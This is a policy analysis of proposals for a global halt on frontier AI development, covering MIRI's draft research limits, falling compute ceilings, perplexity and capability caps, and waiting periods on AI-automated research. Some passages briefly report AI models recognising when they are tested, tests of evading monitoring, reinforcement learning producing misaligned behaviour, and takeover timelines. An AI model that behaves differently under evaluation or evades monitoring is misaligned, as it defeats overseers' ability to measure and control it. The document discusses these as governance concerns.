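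Outsiders can learn far more about methods from Chinese developers' reports than from OpenAI's, though the Chinese companies also withhold some things, especially their training data. DeepSeek described the design and training of its V3 model in detail, and a paper on its R1 reasoning model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a new way to keep a very large training run stable. Around the start of 2026, DeepSeek published another method for stabilising the training of large networks.

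A publication ban would therefore affect universities and Chinese laboratories most, and the leading American companies least. Commercial secrecy is no substitute for a ban, because a company that hides a discovery still uses it, and employees take what they know to their next job. A company can also change its publication policy, as DeepMind did when it became more secretive.

A ban on publication could considerably slow a small hidden group. At the rate Patel and Han measured for public designs and data, a group that discovered nothing itself could close a hundredfold gap in about ten years by reading other people's work. If researchers stopped publishing, the group would have to find new methods itself or steal them. It would still have everything published before the ban, including all 36 of the innovations in Barnett's study.

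Limits on publication would also deprive inspectors of information. Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on what developers publish about their models, and governments would need such estimates to decide when to lower the training limits. They would have to use confidential reports instead, and so would depend more on the honesty of the laboratories they were inspecting.

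## What would limits on AI research cost science?

Secrecy would be only part of the loss to science. Many AI researchers would lose their field. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, which is an estimate of both how well a ban might work and how much science it would end. Scientists in other fields would miss out on better general-purpose models and on methods they might have borrowed from AI. Some researchers would also drop legal projects because they could not tell whether the law allowed them.

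### What other fields take from AI research

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer. Google researchers had designed the transformer for translating text. Their work would have been restricted research under MIRI's September draft because it made leading models better and cheaper to train. An exemption for biology protects researchers who apply such a method to proteins, but not those who invent it for another purpose. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* made a similar objection to the six-month pause campaigners proposed in 2023, arguing that large AI systems would have benefits nobody could foresee.

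Scientists also gain when existing capabilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* attributed a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. If that fall would otherwise have continued, five years without it would leave a laboratory paying about 240 times as much for the same work as it would have paid with it. Poorer universities would be hurt most.

### What general models contributed in 2026

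On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Nobody can yet read it as an explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians can now rely on the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but they still have to work out why it is true.

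Four days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a general model doing work that biologists usually give to specialised ones. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested (10.9%) attached to their target, compared with the 19% originally reported by the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The two teams ran separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. On a computer benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has tested those designs in a laboratory.

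A halt that began when MIRI published its November 2025 draft would have prevented GPT-6, and probably the proof as well. If a halt began today, scientists could keep using both models, which they have hardly started to do, but they would lose whatever the next models would have added.

That loss would probably vary widely between fields. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, so better models lead to new mathematics almost at once. Medicine advances more slowly. The AI news site Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that cancer research is held back more by a lack of measurements than by a lack of intelligence. AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades building a large, clean database of protein structures, and no such database exists for cancer. Finding out whether a drug keeps patients in remission for five years also takes five years. Emilia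 Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, takes a similar view in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, though she thinks AI could transform medicine if people build it for that purpose.

Existing models can already help scientists design proteins, write analysis code and decide which experiments to run. Better models might do this well enough to shorten drug trials, for example by finding early signs in the blood that a drug is working. But Transformer points out that training a model to find such signs would require data from human trials, and those trials would have to run at their present speed.

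Nobody appears to have estimated the total loss to science in money, discoveries or lives. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, or about 9.8 million a year. If a halt on AI delayed by one year a treatment that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 98,000 more people would die. The halt would cause none of these deaths if the treatment was waiting for a clinical trial rather than for better AI.

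### Five examples under Article VIII

How much of this research a halt would stop depends on how broadly Article VIII restricts research. The table shows how each draft would apply to five projects, based on an interpretation of the wording, not on rulings by MIRI. "Probably banned" follows the drafters' commentary, since the drafts leave open whether the research would be controlled or banned.

| Project | September 2025 | November 2025 |
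|---|---|---|
| A faster attention algorithm | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Compressing a model so that it runs cheaply | Restricted, perhaps only controlled | Probably free, unless it defeats monitoring |
| A protein-design model | Probably free | Free |
| An interpretability finding that also improves training | Probably banned once it improves training | Unclear |
| A method for selecting training data | Probably banned | Unclear, unless the gain is very large |

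A faster attention algorithm makes AI more efficient to develop, which is enough to meet the September draft's test. The test in the November draft is whether the algorithm would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". A method like FlashAttention might halve the time a training run takes without changing the run's size in FLOP, and the draft does not specify whether computational resources are measured in time or in FLOP.

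Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. The September draft covers the efficiency of "deployment, or use", so it would restrict this, though officials might only monitor it because MIRI wants people to keep using existing models. The November item on training methods mentions only the resources needed to develop a system, but a method that compressed a very capable model enough to run on a home computer could still count as undermining verification.

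Designing proteins with a specialised model is the easiest case. The November exemption for drug discovery covers it, and the September draft probably does not restrict it, because building a model with known methods does not improve the methods behind frontier models. The limits on training could still hinder such work. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and both drafts forbid training runs of that size without special permission. The September draft requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to grant that permission.

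Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Neither draft restricts this work in itself, but the September draft would cover any finding that shows how to train models better, however small the gain. The November draft would cover such a finding only if the gain is significant, which researchers often can't know until they have run the experiment.

Whether the limits would cover data selection also depends on the size of the gain. The September definition names "data curation". The November draft does not, although its item on training methods could include it. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from better data over six years is about 1.5-fold a year, which few people would call dramatic. Scher concedes that data improvements may be hard to define in an agreement, and suggests cruder rules, such as a limit on how much AI-generated text developers may use.

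The November draft would allow more research than the September draft, but it doesn't make clear whether three of the five projects would be allowed. The September draft is clearer mainly because it restricts so much.

Neither version deals well with a scientist who wants a general model to become better at biology. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical model trained only on medical facts that a weaker AI has extracted from research papers, so that the new model learns nothing about programming or human psychology. MIRI thinks such a model might conceivably produce cures for cancer before it showed any sign of danger. But it expects that continuing to improve the model at medicine would eventually make it generally smarter, and it would prefer that nobody try. On this view, the exemption for medicine is safe only up to some level of ability, which the draft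 does not specify.

### Legal work near the line

Under MIRI's proposal, a Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions about doubtful cases and revise the boundaries as the field changed. This would help, but Article VIII sets no deadline for the division's replies and gives researchers no right of appeal. Researchers would also have to disclose their unpublished ideas to get a ruling.

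Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk areas could register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication, with software doing most of the checking. They would also have to stop developing their code in public. Scher admits that it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead, and that well-meaning officials could damage research that nobody meant to restrict.

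A researcher who might go to prison for misjudging the line has a strong reason to stay well away from it, and so does the university that employs her. Officials would have a similar incentive to be cautious, because they would take the blame if they approved something dangerous, while few people would notice a useful discovery that never happened.

American research on dangerous germs gives some idea of the size of the effect. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could work with such organisms and how. In 2010, Dias and colleagues found that published research on anthrax and Ebola had grown because the government was spending far more on it. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before, and scientists left the field at a higher rate. An AI halt would impose similar burdens, probably without the extra funding.

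### Research meant to make AI safe

Several methods that began as safety research have made AI more useful or more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to get AI systems to do what people want. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. In 2023, OpenAI trained a program to check each step of a mathematical argument and used it to choose among a model's attempts. The model solved 78% of the test problems with this checker, compared with 72% with a checker trained only on final answers. OpenAI presented the method partly as a way to reward reasoning that people endorse.

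Interpretability research has also helped people design new models. Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Researchers at Stanford then used tests based on induction heads to design H3, a network meant to handle long texts with less computation.

Under the September draft, all of these would probably have been restricted research. The November draft might have allowed some of them, but its exemption covers specific applications such as medicine, not making general-purpose models safe. Governments could add an exemption for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so somebody would still have to review the results.

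The halt exists to give safety researchers time. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the field of alignment has a several-year record of solving its problems. Researchers could still study existing models during the halt, and much of that work needs only a small cluster. They could not test their methods on more capable models or have such models do the research for them. Scher and colleagues consider handing the research to AI an irresponsible gamble, since the first systems able to do it might themselves be misaligned.

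A halt could also free a lot of computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its research compute in July 2026. A company in that position could use eight times as much compute for safety and still have half of its research compute left. Someone would have to pay for the extra safety work, though. The September draft funds inspections through compulsory contributions from member states, but relies on voluntary contributions for safety research.

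### Weighing the cost against the risk

MIRI holds that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance is not fixed. He thinks careful developers can make it very small, which is part of why he opposes a halt. According to Transformer, he has also conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

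*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to weigh the benefits of superintelligence against its risks, counting only the years of life that people alive today can expect. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that if a safe superintelligence were built, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. On those figures, building superintelligence immediately gives people more expected years of life than never building it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

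A halt delays superintelligence instead of preventing it for ever, and the risk may fall while people wait. If S is a person's chance of surviving the wait and P is the chance of catastrophe at the end of it:

expected years of life = 40 × (1 − S) + S × (1 − P) × 1,400

The table applies this to halts of different lengths, assuming that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Chance of catastrophe today | No halt | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
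|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 860 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,090 | 1,020 | 840 |
| 50% | 700 | 880 | 910 | 810 |
| 95% | 70 | 550 | 740 | 770 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% would be worse off under any of these halts, while someone who puts it at 95% would be better off under all of them. Someone in the middle would want a halt of about ten years.

The result depends heavily on whether safety research keeps reducing the risk during the halt. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the restrictions slow safety research so much that the risk falls by only 1% a year. A ten-year halt would then reduce life expectancy from 700 years to about 610, instead of raising it to 910. In this model, exempting safety research could matter more than the exact length of the halt.

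Bostrom's assumptions also favour building superintelligence soon. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33%. People may care less about distant years. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting later years by 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

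There is also a moral objection. In expected years of life, a 97% chance that everybody dies is the same as the certain death of 97% of people, and hardly anyone would accept those deaths to give the survivors very long lives. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation also omits future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, and Bostrom leaves them for later work. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* looks at humanity's survival instead and finds that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a much higher risk.

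Some people who could gain a lot from AI research would rather wait. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allows a more careful approach to AI.

All of these calculations concern delaying superintelligence, which a cap on training would also do for a while. Restricting research would do additional harm to science from the first day, but most of the benefit would come later. In a two-year halt, the restrictions would mainly be insurance against a sudden breakthrough, but a twenty-year halt might fail without them.

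## Could a halt last without limits on research or chip production?

Limits on research would harm science from the first day of a halt, so supporters of a halt have good reason to look for a version that does not restrict research or chip production. Governments could lower the cap on training compute as methods improve, limit models' capabilities instead of the resources used to train them, restrict only the research that AI systems carry out, or end the halt before better methods undermine it.

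### A ceiling that falls as algorithms improve

In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down the large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Governments and militaries would not be exempt.

A draft treaty for a global compute cap put a similar idea into legal language later that year. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, the same figure MIRI later chose, and regulate those above 10²¹. Member states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, because the drafters expected dangerous systems to need less computing power over time. The draft defines algorithmic improvement, but none of its articles restricts it.

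If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and governments cut the ceiling on training compute to a third, the effective compute of the largest legal run stays the same. Developers of permitted models can still build what they could before, provided the new methods help their kind of model as much as they help frontier models. Researchers can publish freely, and nobody has to monitor them.

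Inspectors have to find smaller and smaller runs. The table shows how long a single H100 would take to complete the largest legal run if the ceiling started at 10²⁴ FLOP. The yearly rates are Patel and Han's estimate from small experiments, MIRI's threefold figure, and Anson Ho's best guess.

| Years into the halt | 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 years | 32 years | 32 years |
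| 5 | 3.3 years | 7 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10 | 4 months | 5 hours | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1.4 days | 0.3 seconds | Effectively none |

A gaming PC with a high-end graphics card has roughly a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity. By the tenth year, at the threefold rate, its owner could exceed the ceiling in two days or less. An ordinary computer with a hundredth of an H100's capacity would take about three weeks. A commenter on an online forum concluded that a permanent moratorium would require governments to secure, confiscate or destroy every personal computer and smartphone, unless physical limits or enforcement stopped algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues reject such control of personal devices, which is one reason their drafts would also restrict research.

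At the slowest rate, a falling ceiling looks workable for a decade or more. In the tenth year, inspectors would still be looking for clusters of specialised chips, though quite small ones. But governments would have to know the rate to set the ceiling correctly, and published estimates range from 1.57× to 20× a year. A yearly meeting is also too slow if progress is fast. At 10× a year, the ceiling could be ten times too high by the next meeting, so the original ceiling would need at least a tenfold safety margin.

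Training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have blocked Grok 4 but allowed more capable models released in 2026.

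### Limits on what a model can do

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of pieces of text in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave the piece that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Log-perplexity is essentially the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pre-training.

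On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Under Pachocki's version, a company would promise not to cross a given loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This plan is meant to slow development, but it would halt it if nobody could meet the condition.

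One large advantage of a limit on perplexity over a limit on FLOP is that better pre-training methods do not weaken it. If somebody finds a way to reach 0.70 with a hundredth of the computing power, the resulting model is still forbidden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027. If he is right, a limit on FLOP would weaken especially quickly.

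Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

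| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is far more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is. Inspectors who could read the training code would probably catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They would also need a common test, because each company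 now measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 杨 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train.

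Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the perplexity of the base model behind each one, and fitted a linear model that predicts capability score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a limit would have left about half of the progress (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Under the limit, a gain of 20 points would take almost three years instead of one and a half.

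Ivanov doubts that the result applies exactly to the leading companies. The true figure could be higher, because a company that could no longer improve its base models would put all its effort into post-training. It could also be lower, because open models can learn from stronger closed ones, which would also be improving more slowly. Even so, progress at half the present speed is far too fast for a halt that has to last twenty years.

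Kaplan would therefore add other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the capability score would not weaken as pre-training or reinforcement learning methods improved. But capability is hard to score because some models can tell when they are being tested, and Lorica points out that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has remained useful.

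### Whether a capability limit can bind a secret project

An inspector can't measure a model's perplexity without the model, or at least its developer's records. A company that has agreed to inspections can easily provide these, and Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside AI companies for this purpose. A secret project would not submit its model, so governments would first have to find its chips, buildings or staff, as they would under a limit on FLOP.

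Better training methods make that search harder. Under a capability limit alone, legal laboratories could keep looking for ways to train with less computing power, and they would want to because it saves them money. If they published what they found, or somebody stole it, a secret project would need fewer chips to exceed the limit. A capability limit can keep legal models from becoming dangerous without restricting research, but it doesn't stop the breakout time from shrinking.

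Governments could ban training runs that use too much computing power or produce too capable a model. This would address the main weakness of a cap on computing power alone, which is that legal runs can slowly become good enough to be dangerous. It would do little to stop training on a hidden cluster.

### Limits on automated research alone

Another way to spare most scientists is to restrict only research by AI systems. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a company at or near the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that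 the wait could grow over time.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), he argues that even a short delay prevents the fastest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor. The delay also gives people time to study the model. Human researchers could keep working as before, and governments would not have to track them or limit chip production.

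The effect is small, however. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might progress to superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research slows only a little because the company can keep using its previous AI model, which is almost as good. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait would probably be longer, because a 60-day wait adds less delay per day than a 14-day wait.

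Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that developers need about six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits would total only twelve weeks. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

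The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants a stricter version, in which the waiting period starts only when the company releases the model to the public. The reasoning, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model certainly should not let that model build its successor. For example, Anthropic has three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released by early December, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Under Patel's rule, it could not use any of the three for capabilities research, however long the pause lasted.

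A halt would leave no new frontier models for a waiting period to apply to, so the equivalent rule would forbid existing models from doing AI research at all. If AI now makes better methods arrive two to three times as fast, such a ban would lengthen the time needed to close a hundredfold gap from between 1.4 and 2.1 years to about 4.2. The extra two or three years would be worthwhile, and the ban would harm science much less than Article VIII would. But human researchers would still improve algorithms at the rate they managed without AI, so the ban could not keep a training cap effective for twenty years. It would also fail to stop people from doing AI research with downloaded models in private.

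Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement could be stricter or looser than this, depending on how it defines the term. Parekh distinguishes between people doing research with AI's help, AI doing most of the work under human supervision, and AI building its successor with nobody involved. He thinks the industry is now at the supervised stage. If a ban covered only research with nobody involved, a company could comply by having an employee approve each experiment. A ban on supervised research would immediately affect the leading companies, including Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of research and development in August.

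### A halt that ends before better methods undermine it

A short halt may not need limits on research. How short depends on the rate of progress and on how far the dangerous capability lies beyond the largest legal run. If the gap is a hundredfold, a fixed ceiling fails after about ten years at Patel and Han's slow rate, four years if progress is threefold a year, and two if it is tenfold. If the gap is tenfold, those times halve to about five years, two years and one year.

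Governments would know neither the rate of progress nor the size of the gap. A one-year halt would be reasonably safe in all of these cases, though only barely in the worst one. A five-year halt would be safe only if progress is slow or the gap is very large. A sudden discovery could make even a one-year halt unsafe. An advance as big as the transformer, which cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, would immediately use up most of a tenfold gap, and ordinary progress of threefold a year would close the rest in about four months.

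Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. This is something like a very short halt. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 14% in six weeks. Neither that gain nor chip production matters much over so short a period.

It is harder to say whether an extra year would be worth having. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the risks of powerful AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models provide excellent evidence of how AI can go wrong, so extra time is now useful. Lifland agrees that time is valuable but does not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with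 AI's help. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades.

If they are right, a short halt would end with the main problem unsolved. Developers would also resume with better methods and more chips. If methods improved threefold each year, the same training run would have nine times as much effective compute after two years, so developers would make up part of the delay in the first few months after the halt.

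Some advocates would prefer to end the halt when certain conditions are met. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace. Both his reason for stopping and his condition for restarting are sensible, but nobody can promise that such a pause will be short. Governments that adopted it would need to have limits on research ready in case it lasted longer than they hoped.

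A short halt makes the most sense as a first step. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. Negotiators would then have a better idea of how fast algorithms are improving when they decide whether to restrict research and chip production. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

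### The case against any halt

Amodei rejects even a short halt. He cites the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about safety supports the other two. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they are willing to hold a model back. A careful company at the front of the field can set standards that its competitors copy, partly because talented researchers prefer to work there. Its AI may also be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. Amodei would expect the world to lose that influence and those defences if Anthropic stopped.

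He also has personal reasons to care about the delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to make most major diseases curable within five to ten years.

Parekh reports that Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A pause in the United States alone could therefore not last long without giving up the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* points out that a wider pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. Anthropic has nonetheless suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development. It gave Scientific American's readers few details of how this would work, beyond comparing it to treaties on intermediate-range missiles and demanding credible proof that laboratories had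 slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine.

Halt advocates agree that the US lead over China is too short for the slowdown they want, so they conclude that the United States needs an agreement with China. Lifland criticises Amodei for saying little about such an agreement in the second essay. Amodei did include coordination with China in the September plan, but warned that compliance would be hard to verify.

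Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that even Anthropic's best practices are close to adequate for superintelligence. He adds that a company racing to set high standards also encourages its rivals to race. His criticism seems fair, since success with current models is weak evidence about systems much more capable than the people supervising them. But advocates of a halt have no direct evidence about those systems either, and a halt that collapsed could leave the least careful developers in the lead.

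One of Amodei's own proposals comes close to a halt. His suggested law would set capability thresholds and forbid companies to train or deploy a model past a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. If nobody could demonstrate those gains, frontier development in the United States would stop until somebody did. The law would then have the same weakness as other capability limits, because while American companies waited, better algorithms and more chips would make it easier for a secret project, or a country not bound by the law, to cross the threshold.
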